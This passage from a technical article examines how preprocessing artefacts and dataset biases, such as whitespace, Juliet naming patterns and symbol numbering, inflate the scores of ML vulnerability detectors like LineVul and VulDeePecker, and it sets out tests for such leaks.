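There is another reason not to read much into LineVul's stability on SARD. Das and colleagues also edited the flaws themselves, and some edits preserved the flaw while others removed it. For all ten types of flaw they studied, LineVul never changed its prediction after an edit that removed the flaw. If a model still labels a function vulnerable after the flaw is gone, keeping the same label when only the indentation changes is little evidence of robustness. Renaming identifiers did lower LineVul's precision considerably, so it was not completely insensitive to edits.

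In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection*, Li, Qi and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect. They trained several models on a rearranged version of PrimeVul, each with its usual normalisation, and tested them under three normalisation rules. The first collapsed repeated spaces and removed tabs and line breaks, the second did the same but kept line breaks, and the third left the code unchanged. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of vulnerable functions a model flags and the share of non-vulnerable functions it clears, for which guessing gives 50%.

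The models generally did best when the test data was formatted the same way as the training data. PDBERT, which was pretrained partly to predict dependencies between parts of a program, normally keeps line breaks. It had a balanced accuracy of about 78% in the main experiments. Removing line breaks from only the test data lowered its performance by about 6.9%. PDBERT would still have scored above 70%, whether that drop is in percentage points or relative to its original score.

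This result does not favour either explanation. PDBERT had always seen line breaks in training, so it could have lost performance because it used them to follow the code, because they differed between the classes, or because the new input was unfamiliar. Li and colleagues could have ruled out unfamiliarity by retraining it without line breaks, but they did not. Retraining did rule it out for LineVul on Big-Vul, and the loss there was still far larger than PDBERT's.

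They note that the standard preprocessing for CodeBERT removes extra spaces, tabs and line breaks. Trimmed code is therefore closer to CodeBERT's usual input than the indented code in LineVul's original files. Since researchers normally use CodeBERT without indentation, it would be odd if removing indentation left the model unable to analyse C functions.

### Did the two classes differ in indentation?

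This evidence makes a leak the better explanation, but it is indirect. None of these studies counts how many functions in each class of Big-Vul are indented, so the link between indentation and the label is inferred from the scores.

The scores also do not show which class kept its indentation. The vulnerable functions may have lost theirs while the others kept it, or the reverse, or both classes may have had leading spaces in different amounts. Trimming would erase the difference in all three cases, so a retrained model would lose the same information.

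According to *Dataset Card for "bigvul"*, the unofficial copy of Big-Vul has separate columns for the code before the fix, the code after it and the label, so a short script could calculate the share of indented lines in each class. But LineVul used the "processed_func" column of its own files, which someone may have processed differently. The count would have to use that column to show how much indentation each class had in LineVul's data.

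Big-Vul's non-vulnerable functions come from the same files as the vulnerable ones, as Le and colleagues describe. Functions in the same file usually follow the same style, so programmers' habits should produce little difference between the classes. Indentation can reveal which project a function comes from, for instance by the number of spaces per level, and some projects may have a larger share of vulnerable functions. That would help a model somewhat, but it would not separate the vulnerable functions in a file from the others.

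A spacing pattern could produce LineVul's results on its own only if it appeared in about 86% of the vulnerable functions and only 0.3% of the others. Ordinary variation in style is unlikely to separate the classes that cleanly, but a script that trimmed or reformatted only one class could easily do so.

Fix commits that tidy up spacing are a more natural source of differences, but there are probably too few of them to leave a mark on 86% of the vulnerable class. *DiverseVul* lists them among the causes of wrong labels, but they account for only part of the 75% of labels that failed the check. The rest include flaws spread over several functions and functions that changed only to fit a repair elsewhere.

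*LineVD* dropped every function with purely cosmetic changes, such as changes to whitespace, from its copy of Big-Vul. It also removed functions whose text was improperly truncated, so Big-Vul's extraction scripts, or some later step, had damaged part of the code before anyone trained a detector on it. It is still unknown whether a similar fault stripped the indentation from one class in LineVul's files.

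## What other traces of data preparation have detectors used?

Researchers have found giveaways in the data of other detectors too. In three cases, they describe the data in enough detail to tell whether the giveaway was already in the source material or came from preprocessing. This matters because fixing a script removes a giveaway that the script created, but one in the source material returns in every dataset built from it until someone cleans it out.

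### VulDeePecker

*VulDeePecker* (2018) describes a detector that classifies short extracts of code instead of whole functions. VulDeePecker finds each call to a library function, such as strcpy, and gathers the statements that affect the call's arguments or depend on them. It removes comments, replaces the programmers' names for variables and functions with symbols such as VAR1 and FUN1, and cuts the snippet to 50 tokens. A recurrent neural network, which processes tokens in sequence, then classifies the snippet. The paper reports an F1 of 0.87 for buffer errors, such as overflows. About 94% of the programs collected for this type of flaw came from SARD, and the rest came from open-source projects.

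In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) re-examined this dataset, which has 39,757 snippets for buffer errors, 26% of them vulnerable. They noticed in a random sample that some buffer sizes seemed to occur in only one class, so they counted the sizes of character arrays across the dataset.

| Buffer size | Occurrences | Share in non-vulnerable snippets |
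|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70 | 75.7% |
| 32 | 116 | 99.1% |
| 100 | 6,364 | 67.8% |
| 128 | 26 | 92.3% |
| 1,024 | 100 | 96.0% |

The sizes were in the source material before VulDeePecker's preprocessing, but they are a weaker clue than they appear from the percentages. Since 74% of all snippets are non-vulnerable, the shares for sizes 3 and 100 are close to the average. Sizes 32, 128 and 1,024 are nearly exclusive to the non-vulnerable class, but they occur only 242 times in a dataset with more than 29,000 non-vulnerable snippets, so a rule based on them would cover very little of the data.

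The network may not have received the sizes at all. Arp and colleagues replaced numbers as well as names, so a size became a symbol such as INT0, and 32 and 1,024 could look identical. (The original paper describes replacing only variable and function names, so VulDeePecker's own pipeline may have kept the numbers.)

Arp and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation to find out which tokens the network relied on. This method passes a model's output back through its layers and assigns a share of it to each token. They kept the ten most relevant tokens of every training snippet. INT1 was among them in 71% of snippets, an opening parenthesis in 61%, an asterisk in 47% and a comma in 26%. Brackets and commas are common in both classes, and they conclude that the network relies on combinations of artefacts.

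The ranking alone does not establish this. Common tokens would rank high for almost any model, because ten tokens are a fifth of a full snippet and a token that occurs several times has several chances to be among them. The number symbols may also contain real evidence. If each different number in a snippet gets its own symbol, code that reserves 100 bytes and copies 100 contains only INT0, while code that reserves 50 and copies 100 also contains INT1.

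Arp and colleagues' comparison with simpler models is stronger evidence. They trained a linear support vector machine on short runs of neighbouring tokens, and runs of three worked best. The model gives each run a weight and adds up the weights of the runs it finds. They also tried AutoSklearn, which automatically selects and combines standard models. In the table, AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen vulnerable snippet above a randomly chosen non-vulnerable one.

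| Model | Parameters | AUC | Recall at 2.9% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 1,200,000 | 0.984 | 0.818 |
| Linear model | 66,000 | 0.986 | 0.963 |
| AutoSklearn | 850,000 | 0.982 | 0.894 |

VulDeePecker's developers reported a recall of 0.820 at the same false positive rate, so a faulty rerun does not explain its lower recall here. At this dataset's base rate, these recall and false positive rates give an F1 of about 0.94 for the linear model and 0.86 for VulDeePecker.

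A linear model that uses only three tokens at a time cannot trace a buffer from its declaration to the call that overflows it, so its score shows that most labels in this dataset can be predicted without that analysis. The score does not prove that the neural network used the same combinations of tokens. Arp and colleagues also did not remove the suspected tokens and retrain, so their study has no figure comparable to LineVul's drop from 0.90 to 0.40 to show how much the artefacts contributed.

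VulDeePecker's preprocessing caused a different problem by removing evidence that a detector needs. In these two snippets, we assume that src holds at least 50 bytes.

```c
char buf[10];
memcpy(buf, src, 50);
```

```c
char buf[100];
memcpy(buf, src, 50);
```

The first overflows its buffer and the second does not. Once a script has replaced the names and numbers, both read as follows.

```c
char VAR0[INT0];
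memcpy(VAR0, VAR1, INT1);
```

No detector can classify both correctly from this text. Cutting snippets to 50 tokens can have the same result. In an example from Arp and colleagues, the cut removes the value of a string, so its length is unknown, and a generic symbol replaces the size of the buffer that should hold it. The snippet keeps its label, but depending on the surrounding code, it may no longer contain anything that justifies that label. A model can then lower its training loss only by using other features.

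VulDeePecker reports that snippets appearing with both labels were deleted during labelling. Because labelling came before renaming, this check would have missed snippets that became identical only after they were renamed.

### Juliet

In one experiment on buffer errors, VulDeePecker's F1 was 0.93 on snippets from SARD and 0.81 on 266 snippets from open-source projects. Its developers suspect it did worse on real software because they had too few real examples for training. The gap may also arise because SARD's synthetic programs contain regularities that real code lacks.

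The most obvious ones are in the Juliet suite. Besides its "good" and "bad" function names, it has variables with names such as "dataBadBuffer", and comments that begin with "FLAW" in the vulnerable version and "FIX" in the safe one. (A third kind, "POTENTIAL FLAW", can appear in both.)

Ziems and Wu (2021), in *Security Vulnerability Detection Using Deep Learning Natural Language Processing*, expected that models trained on the raw SARD files would rely on the words "good" and "bad". They removed both words and all comments, formatted every file in the same way, and reached an accuracy of over 93%. They did not also train on the uncleaned files, so their expectation is plausible but untested. Removing the words may also leave part of the clue behind, because one of Juliet's safe functions, "goodG2B", becomes "G2B", which is still distinctive.

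Germano, Vieira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Biased Synthetic Data Effects on Large Language Model-Based Software Vulnerability Detection*, found two further patterns that do not depend on any telling word. They started from 64,099 Juliet test cases for C and C++ and split each into a vulnerable and a non-vulnerable file, using markers in the code that separate the two versions. They list four biases:

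1. Names of functions and variables that contain words such as "good" or "bad".
2. Comments that point out the flaw or the fix.
3. Functions declared as "static void", which nearly all non-vulnerable files contain (99.7%), compared with 8.3% of the vulnerable files.
4. A "cascade", meaning a function that just calls several others in turn, which appears in 99.6% of non-vulnerable files and 0.01% of vulnerable ones.

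All four come from the source material. The last two probably reflect how Juliet's templates present safe code, with each safe variant in its own static function and a main function that calls them one after another. Preprocessing still played a part. A Juliet file usually contains both the safe and vulnerable versions of a test case, so the cascade could identify a whole file as safe only after someone had split the versions into separate files.

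A rule that flags every file without a cascade would classify 99.8% of the files correctly, and a rule that flags every file without a "static void" function would classify 95.7% correctly.

To test whether a model would use the static functions and cascades, Germano and colleagues trained one CodeBERT model on each of two versions of the data. They cleaned the names and comments in both versions, but left the static functions and cascades in the biased one to imitate earlier studies that had overlooked them. They then tested each model on both versions.

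| Training data | Test data | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | Biased | 99.6% | 99.5% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Biased | Unbiased | 63.0% | 54.7% | 99.6% | 70.6% |
| Unbiased | Unbiased | 98.5% | 98.2% | 98.4% | 98.3% |
| Unbiased | Biased | 98.6% | 98.4% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The model trained on biased data had learned to recognise safe code by the two patterns. When they were missing, it flagged almost every vulnerable sample but also about two thirds of the non-vulnerable ones. (That estimate assumes that about 45% of the samples were vulnerable, which is what the reported scores imply. Germano and colleagues describe the classes as equal, but they also cut long files into pieces, and not every piece of a vulnerable file contains the flaw.)

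However, the patterns hardly inflated the score. A model without access to them still reached an F1 of 98.3%, only 1.2 points less than the biased model on its own data. A model can therefore depend heavily on an artefact even when other features would serve it almost as well. In contrast, LineVul had no good substitute for the indentation when retrained on Big-Vul without it.

Detectors trained on the cleaned Juliet data may still rely on features other than the flaws. Germano and colleagues acknowledge that the data could contain clues they missed, and their printed example pair seems to contain one. Both versions create a 50-character buffer and a 100-character buffer, originally named "dataBadBuffer" and "dataGoodBuffer" and now renamed VAR0 and VAR1. The vulnerable version uses VAR0, the safe one uses VAR1, and the rest of the code is identical. A model could classify both correctly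 by comparing the buffer sizes, or merely by associating the name VAR0 with vulnerable code.

The split between training and test data also made the test easier. Juliet has many variants of each flaw, so a random split probably put files very similar to the test files into the training set. For the 98.6% in the last row, Germano and colleagues tested the model on the entire biased dataset, which includes the uncleaned versions of files it had trained on.

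### DeepWukong

DeepWukong used a clue that came from preprocessing alone. It represents code as a program dependence graph, in which each statement is a node and an edge links two statements if one determines whether the other runs or supplies data to it. DeepWukong cuts out the part of the graph around a point of interest, such as a call to a system function, and renames the variables and functions in it. It then converts the text of each statement into a vector. A graph neural network repeatedly combines each node's vector with those of its neighbours, then classifies the whole graph.

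Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *DeepWukong*, introduced the renaming to remove the influence of personal naming habits, so that two copies of the same code with different names would get the same vectors. As they point out, renaming does not affect what a program does, but the numbers in the new names can still differ between the vulnerable and non-vulnerable classes.

In their example, names are numbered in the order they first appear. A repair that uses a new variable can therefore change the numbers in later, unedited lines. Suppose a program reads a length from a message and copies that many bytes. After renaming, the vulnerable version might look like this:

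```c
VAR0 = FUN0(VAR1);
memcpy(VAR2, VAR3, VAR0);
```

The repaired version first compares the length with the size of the buffer.

```c
VAR0 = FUN0(VAR1);
if (VAR0 > VAR2)
    return;
memcpy(VAR3, VAR4, VAR0);
```

The programmer did not change the memcpy line, but its symbols are now different. A model could recognise the repaired version from that line alone and ignore the new check.

In *Beyond Fidelity*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) report a real case that they found by accident while testing detectors on SARD. A preprocessing fault had given the same variables different symbols in vulnerable code and its repaired version. DeepWukong classified both versions correctly, but got both wrong when the researchers changed the symbols' numbering by hand. The change did not affect what either version does, so a detector that analysed the code should have given the same answers as before.

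This is a single pair, and Cheng, Zhao and colleagues do not report how often such differences occur or how much they raise DeepWukong's score. However, the two answers swapped, which suggests that they depended on the numbering. A model confused by unfamiliar symbols might well have given both versions the same label and got one right. The researchers also excluded DeepWukong, VulDeePecker and a third detector, SySeVR, from another experiment because slicing and renaming could add differences unrelated to the flaw.

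### Which models can read which traces

The next table shows which clues remain in the input of three types of detector. It is based on how each type prepares its input, not on tests of every combination.

| Trace | Origin | Raw text (LineVul) | Renamed tokens (VulDeePecker) | Graph with renamed text (DeepWukong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indentation | Probably preprocessing | Yes | No | No |
| "Good" and "bad" in names | Source material | Yes | No | No |
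| "FLAW" and "FIX" comments | Source material | Yes | No | No |
| Buffer sizes | Source material | Yes | If numbers are kept | Yes |
| Numbering of symbols | Preprocessing | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions that are never true | Source material | Yes | No | Yes |

Tests by Das and colleagues are consistent with the row on names. When they replaced the identifiers in SARD samples with symbols, LineVul's precision fell by 67.7 percentage points, but its recall fell by only 0.4. It still flagged almost as many vulnerable functions but raised false alarms on many others, much as CodeBERT did without the static functions and cascades. LineVul had probably relied on the original names to recognise safe code, although the unfamiliar symbols may also have contributed to the false alarms. SySeVR, which renames identifiers before training, lost 10.4 points of recall but only 6.7 points of precision.

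Graph-based detectors ignore whitespace but can still learn other artefacts. *VISION* (2025) proposes a training method for such detectors to address the concern that they too learn accidental correlations in their datasets. One reason is that the graph still contains text. DeepWukong's nodes hold the renamed statements, so the model receives symbol numbers and buffer sizes along with the structure.

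The structure of the code can also contain clues to whether it is vulnerable. Das and colleagues inserted a condition that is never true at the start of each function, which changes the code's graph but not the program's behaviour. DeepWukong's recall fell by 29.0 points and that of ReVeal, another graph-based detector, by 21.4. Das and colleagues found repairs that used a similar condition, such as "if(5!=5)", in 326 of SARD's source files. They suggest that the models had learned to associate these conditions with repaired code. The fall in recall fits this explanation, because the models now missed vulnerable functions they had previously flagged. But ReVeal was affected in much the same way on the dataset from FFmpeg and QEMU, which consists of real code and is unlikely to contain such repairs, so some of the effect may come from the unfamiliar structure itself.

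How exposed a graph-based detector is depends on what its graph includes. An empty print statement lowered ReVeal's recall by 18.4 points but DeepWukong's by only 0.7, because DeepWukong's graph records dependencies between statements and the print statement has none. DeepDFA, which uses only information about data flow, lost less than half a point in both tests. But it was not much better at recognising flaws. When Das and colleagues removed the flaw from vulnerable samples, DeepDFA changed its prediction in fewer than one in five cases for eight of the ten flaw types.

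Cheng, Zhao and colleagues found a similar weakness in all seven detectors they tested, including four that represent code as graphs. They repaired vulnerable SARD functions by hand, in ways that differed from SARD's own repairs but used only tokens already in the dataset. The detectors classified between 10% (DeepWukong) and 32% (IVDetect) of these repaired functions as safe, 55 to 87 percentage points below their accuracy on SARD's own repairs.

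## How can one tell that a detector relies on such a trace?

When the same scripts prepare the training and test data, both contain the same traces, so a high score cannot show whether a detector relies on them. The table lists seven tests that can, roughly from least to most demanding.

| Test | What it requires | What a suspicious result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting formatting properties by class | A short script | The data contain a possible leak | Whether the detector uses it |
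| Training a classifier on formatting alone | A script and a few minutes of training | How high a score the leak can produce | Whether the detector uses it |
| Training a simple model on word counts | Under an hour on a laptop | The labels are predictable without the code's structure | Whether the words are artefacts or real evidence |
| Mismatch test | A trained detector and an edited test set | The predictions depend on the edited feature | Whether the edit merely made the input unfamiliar |
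| Scoring on patched pairs | A trained detector and the repaired functions | The detector cannot tell a flaw from its repair | Which feature it uses instead |
| Attribution | A trained detector and many extra passes per function | Which tokens influenced a prediction | Why they influenced it |
| Retraining test | A complete new training run | How much of the score depended on the feature | Whether the feature leaked the label or helped the model read the code |

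### Counting and formatting-only classifiers

The easiest test is a script that counts how often a formatting property occurs in each class, which requires no model. While cleaning Big-Vul, Bian, Li and colleagues (2026, *Mitigating fix reversal*) found trailing spaces in 59% of the functions that fix commits had changed, but in only 2.3% of the unchanged ones. In MegaVul, another dataset built from fix commits, the figures were 8–9% and 2%.

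The earlier formula for a formatting mark turns these counts into scores. On Big-Vul, a rule that flags every function with a trailing space has a precision of 0.61, a recall of 0.59 and an F1 of 0.60. That F1 is well above LineVul's 0.40 on trimmed code, although the rule ignores everything else in the function. On MegaVul, the same rule has an F1 of about 0.12, hardly better than flagging every function.

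*StagedVulBERT* (2024), a paper on a rival detector, reports that LineVul's original preprocessing removed the indentation from the vulnerable functions only. LineVul's scores had already suggested a one-sided script of this kind. But when *StagedVulBERT* reran LineVul without that step, its F1 was still 0.86. Trimming whitespace from both ends of every line had roughly halved LineVul's F1, so restoring the indentation seems to have left much of the leak in place. The rest of the leak could come from trailing spaces.

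Bian and colleagues also removed trailing spaces from Big-Vul while keeping the indentation, and CodeBERT reached an F1 of only 0.57. This result is only loosely comparable, because they also added repaired functions to the non-vulnerable class and kept all functions from one commit in the same part of the split. The mere presence of trailing spaces also can't explain an F1 of 0.86, since a rule based on it reaches only 0.60. LineVul may have used a finer pattern, such as how many lines end in spaces, or some other clue. Still, trailing spaces now seem at least as likely as indentation to be the trace it relied on.

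Counting tests one property at a time, and only those that someone thinks to count. A small classifier trained only on formatting can combine many properties, such as the share of indented lines, indentation depth, tab use and the number of blank lines. If it scored close to 0.90 on LineVul's files, formatting alone would be enough to produce LineVul's score. The experiment would take minutes, but nobody seems to have published it.

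A classifier meant to expose preprocessing faults should leave out surface features that predict the label for other reasons. Function length is a shortcut feature that no preprocessing script created. In PrimeVul's training set, 0.27% of the shortest fifth of functions are labelled vulnerable, compared with 9.38% of the longest fifth. Bian and colleagues ranked PrimeVul's test functions by length alone and got an AUC of 0.81, against 0.84 for a fine-tuned CodeBERT.

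### Word counts

A model that receives only word counts cannot follow a value from one statement to the next. If it still scores well, most labels must be predictable without analysing what the code does. Risse, Liu and Böhme ran this test in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* with a gradient boosting classifier, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Training and testing took 30 minutes on a laptop. The table compares the classifier's F1 with that of the best published detector they found for each dataset and with the F1 from flagging every function as vulnerable.

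| Dataset | Share vulnerable | F1, flagging everything | F1, word counts | F1, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | 4.5% | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.96 (DeepDFA) |
| Devign | 47.9% | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 (SNOPY) |
| DiverseVul | 5.4% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.48 (CodeT5 Small) |

The word counts came close to the best detectors on Big-Vul and Devign, but the Devign result is weaker than it looks because almost half of that dataset's functions are vulnerable. Flagging every function in Devign scores higher than the word counts and within 0.03 of the best detector. Accuracy is more informative for Devign, where the word counts reached 63% and the best detector 68%, compared with 52% for always answering "non-vulnerable". On DiverseVul the word counts were almost useless. The result is clear for Big-Vul, where the word counts scored high even though few functions are vulnerable.

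That score is hard to reconcile with the trimming experiment by Yin and colleagues. Trimming leaves every word in place, so the retrained LineVul could have used the same words, yet it scored far below 0.86. One possible explanation is that the word counts included whitespace. A program that splits text at every space produces an empty "word" for each extra consecutive space, and counting those would record the indentation. The two experiments also used different copies of Big-Vul. A base rate of 4.5% matches the full dataset of about 265,000 functions, while LineVul's smaller copy has a base rate of 5.8%. The full copy may contain other giveaways, such as near-identical functions in the training and test sets.

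Risse and colleagues acknowledge that they did not prove that detectors use the features their classifier found. Similarly, the linear classifier that matched VulDeePecker does not prove that VulDeePecker uses the same features. Words can also be legitimate evidence of a vulnerability, since a function that calls strcpy is riskier than one that copies nothing. On PrimeVul, Bian and colleagues found that a linear model using word frequencies had an AUC of 0.85, slightly higher than CodeBERT's. But CodeBERT's F1 there was only about 0.2, so there was little performance to explain.

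### Changing the training data, the test data or both

The mismatch test and the retraining test examine the detector itself. In a mismatch test, researchers normalise only the test data. If the score drops, either the model was using something that normalisation removed or it performs worse on a format it wasn't trained on. In a retraining test, they normalise the training data as well, so an unfamiliar format cannot explain a drop.

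Researchers can combine the tests in a two-by-two design. They train one model on raw code and another on normalised code, then test each model on both kinds. The four scores together distinguish cases that would look the same in a single test.

| Explanation | Trained raw, tested raw | Trained raw, tested normalised | Trained normalised, tested raw | Trained normalised, tested normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
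| The model ignores the formatting | High | High | High | High |
| It is merely sensitive to format | High | Lower | Lower | High |
| The formatting leaks the label, and nothing can replace it | High | Low | Low | Low |
| The formatting leaks the label, but other features can replace it | High | Low | High | High |

A model that is merely sensitive to format does well on the format it was trained on and worse on the other, whichever of the two is used for training. Retraining it on normalised data restores its score. If the model relied on a label leak, its score stays lower after retraining unless it learns a substitute, because normalisation has removed the leaked information.

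Germano and colleagues measured all four cells on Juliet, normalising the code by removing the static functions and cascades. Only the second of the four F1 scores was low, which fits the last row. If the detector were merely sensitive to format, the third score should have been lower too.

For LineVul on Big-Vul, Yin and colleagues provide only the first and last cells, and the large fall between them fits the third row. The second cell, which can be filled without new training, would show which class had which mark. If missing indentation marked the vulnerable functions, trimming only the test data would make every function look vulnerable, so LineVul would flag nearly all of them and its F1 would fall to about 0.11. If trailing spaces marked the vulnerable functions, LineVul would instead miss most of them after trimming, while false alarms stayed rare.

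The design cannot separate a leak from useful structure if normalisation removes both, as trimming does. An automatic formatter avoids this problem by giving every function the same layout style, which keeps the structure visible but stops the formatting from depending on the class. A large drop in the detection score after retraining would then point to a leak.

Pintore and colleagues may have run a retraining test by accident. They trained CodeBERT and LineVul on Big-Vul and report F1 scores of 0.40 and 0.91, although LineVul is built on CodeBERT. They do not explain the gap. *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) has a similar gap, with F1 scores of 0.23 for CodeBERT and 0.92 for another transformer. If Pintore and colleagues used CodeBERT's standard preprocessing, their CodeBERT model never received the whitespace that LineVul did. Its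 score would then match LineVul's on trimmed code because neither model received the whitespace. Their third model, CodeT5, reached 0.93, so this explanation requires that it did receive the whitespace.

### Patched pairs

The vulnerable and repaired functions in a patched pair come from the same project and share most of their code, so a detector cannot tell them apart by topic or by a programmer's habits. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) describes the strict scoring method introduced by PrimeVul, which gives a model credit only if it flags the vulnerable version and clears the repaired one. A detector that relies on a mark present in both versions labels them the same and gets no credit.

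Bian and colleagues measured how often a detector gave the vulnerable version in a pair the higher probability, counting ties as half. This measure does not depend on an alarm threshold, and guessing would score 50%. On PrimeVul's 564 test pairs, CodeBERT, UniXcoder, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 scored between 42% and 46%.

A score below 50% suggests that the models use a feature that leads them to the wrong answer, and length is such a feature. Long functions are more often vulnerable in the training data, but repairs tend to add code. In 475 of the 564 pairs, the repaired version was longer.

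A mismatch test by Bian and colleagues supports this explanation. They selected 133 pairs in which the repaired version was longer than the vulnerable one. CodeBERT ranked the vulnerable version higher in only 12% of these pairs. The researchers then added comments from unrelated functions to the vulnerable version. These comments do not change what the code does, but when they made both versions equally long, the figure rose to 83%, and with twice as much padding it reached 91%. Adding the same comments to both versions gave only 20%, so the difference in length mattered far more than the presence of unrelated comments.

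The kind of padding also mattered. With comments made only of hyphens, CodeBERT reached just 28% at equal length and 45% with twice as much padding. A mismatch test that tries only one edit can therefore be misleading about how strongly a detector depends on a feature.

Patched pairs expose a preprocessing artefact only if both versions were preprocessed in the same way. DeepWukong classified one pair correctly because the symbols in the two versions were numbered differently, owing to a preprocessing fault. A detector can also fail on patched pairs for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. In PrimeVul's vulnerable training functions of more than 4,000 tokens, 79% of the fixes lie entirely beyond the first 510 tokens. In those cases, a model that reads only the first 510 tokens receives identical text for both versions.

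A detector that separates the vulnerable and patched versions may still not have recognised the flaw. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained a linear classifier on the internal activations of a language model. The classifier ranked three quarters of the pairs correctly, although the model's written verdicts did not separate the two versions. But the signal it used followed the code that patches add, which is easier to recognise than the removal of a vulnerability.

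### Attribution

Attribution is the only one of these tests that is meant to show what a detector used in a particular function. Al Debeyan and colleagues applied a method called layered integrated gradients to LineVul. The method starts from a blank input, moves step by step towards the real one, and scores each token by how strongly it changes the output along the way. The researchers added up the token scores in each line and treated every line with a positive total as contributing to the prediction.

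The contributing lines included 62% of the vulnerable lines in the functions that LineVul correctly flagged, though the paper's conclusion gives 57%. In 39% of these functions, at least one comment line contributed.

Both percentages are difficult to interpret without a chance level. If half of all lines had positive totals, a random selection of the same size would cover about 50% of the vulnerable lines and include a comment in about half of the functions that have exactly one comment line. So the 62% is weak evidence that LineVul relied on the vulnerable lines, and the 39% is weak evidence that it relied on comments.

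Al Debeyan and colleagues saw two biases in these results, so they removed comments and added repaired functions to the non-vulnerable class. They hoped the repaired functions would stop LineVul from treating a risky-looking call as proof of a flaw. These changes raised F1 from 0.92 to 0.96 and increased the share of vulnerable lines covered to 68%. They did not correct for whitespace.

The higher F1 is puzzling if LineVul relied on formatting. Suppose that the repaired functions were formatted like the vulnerable ones. The cleaned data had 7,716 vulnerable functions and roughly 8,900 repaired ones (5% of the original non-vulnerable class). A classifier that used only the formatting would flag both groups. Even with no other false alarms, its precision would be

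7,716 / (7,716 + 8,900) = 0.46.

Al Debeyan and colleagues report a precision of 0.98 and a recall of 0.95.

Other results make it unlikely that LineVul learned to tell flaws from repairs. When Bian and colleagues trained CodeBERT on Big-Vul with the repaired functions included, it ranked only 60% of the test pairs correctly.

The repaired functions may also have been missing from the test set, although Al Debeyan and colleagues describe the new scores as results on the cleaned dataset. A test set without repaired functions would explain the high precision but not the high recall. In the training data, fewer than half of the functions with the suspicious formatting would have been vulnerable. A model that used only the formatting would then give each one a probability of about 0.46, below LineVul's threshold of 0.5, so it would flag none of them.

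The most likely explanation is that the repaired functions, which came from a separate field of Big-Vul, were formatted differently from the vulnerable ones. If LineVul's preprocessing removed indentation only from the vulnerable functions, as *StagedVulBERT* reports, the repaired functions would have kept theirs and looked like ordinary non-vulnerable code. Missing indentation would then have identified vulnerable functions as reliably as before. The cleaning also dropped 3,184 vulnerable functions, and F1 would rise further if LineVul had missed an unusually large share of those. Counting the indented lines in the vulnerable, repaired and ordinary non-vulnerable functions would show whether their formatting differed.

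Pintore and colleagues turned the comparison between influential lines and flawed lines into a measure called Detection Alignment (DA). For each line l of a vulnerable function, let r be the line's relevance to the prediction, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and let g be 1 if the line is flawed and 0 if it is not. Then

DA = Σ min(r, g) / Σ max(r, g),

where both sums run over all lines. DA is 1 if the flawed lines have full relevance and the others have none. A vulnerable function that the detector misses counts as 0, and the final figure is the average over all vulnerable functions.

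They tested every model on Big-Vul and calculated relevance in several ways. The table gives the results for first-layer attention weights, layer-wise relevance propagation adapted to transformers, and integrated gradients.

| Training data | Model | F1 | DA, attention | DA, relevance propagation | DA, integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big-Vul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
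| Big-Vul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Big-Vul | CodeT5 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| Devign | CodeT5 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

If every line had full relevance, DA would equal the share of flawed lines, which has a median of 7% in Big-Vul's vulnerable functions. The measured values are only a little higher. The models trained on Devign had F1 scores close to 0.11, the score for flagging every function, yet their alignment was no worse than that of models with an F1 above 0.9. Whatever raised LineVul's F1 to 0.91 did not make it focus more on the flawed lines. This is consistent with a formatting leak, but equally consistent with any other clue outside those lines.

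Line-level attribution is particularly bad at revealing a trace spread over the whole function. Suppose a function has 40 lines, and the indentation of each line adds 0.02 to the model's score. One line also contains a flawed call to memcpy, which adds another 0.10. The indentation then accounts for 0.80 of the total 0.90, or 89%. But the memcpy line scores 0.12 and every other line scores 0.02, so a ranking of lines puts the flaw first and the detector appears to have found it.

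DA does not reliably correct this impression, because its value depends on how the relevance scores are rescaled. Dividing every line's relevance by the highest value gives the other 39 lines a relevance of 0.17 and a DA of 0.13. Subtracting the lowest value before dividing gives those lines a relevance of 0 and a perfect DA of 1.

Missing indentation is even harder to find, because attribution can only score tokens that are present. If the vulnerable functions had lost their leading spaces, the clue would be the first word of each line, which becomes a different token when no space precedes it. Attribution would then highlight ordinary words of code, and a reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the detector relies on what the code does.

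Summing the scores by kind of token instead of by line would help detect traces that consist of extra tokens. All leading spaces would form one group and all trailing spaces another, so many small contributions would add up to a visible total. For missing spaces, researchers can restore the indentation in a flagged function and check whether the prediction changes, which amounts to a mismatch test on a single function.

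## How can the traces be removed without creating new ones?

When a test finds a formatting difference between the classes, the natural fix is to run the same cleaning step on every function. The step has to be strong enough to remove the whole difference, but a strong step may also delete the flaw that the detector has to find.

### From trimming to renaming

Suppose a dataset contains the earlier function copy_name and its repaired version, and a faulty script has reformatted only the vulnerable one.

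```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int len)
{
if (len > 64) return -1;
memcpy(dst, src, len);
return 0;
}
```

```c
int copy_name(char *dst, const char *src, int len)
{
    /* reject bad lengths */
    if (len < 0 || len > 64)
        return -1;
    memcpy(dst, src, len);
    return 0;
}
```

Trimming the spaces around every line in both versions removes the difference in indentation. But only the vulnerable version has "return -1;" on the same line as the condition, and a detector that receives line breaks could still learn to use that difference.

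A formatter would place the statement the same way in both versions, though formatters usually keep comments and some blank lines. Parsing and reprinting is more thorough. A program builds a syntax tree from the code and prints new text from the tree alone, so none of the original layout survives. If it also drops comments, the vulnerable version becomes:

```c
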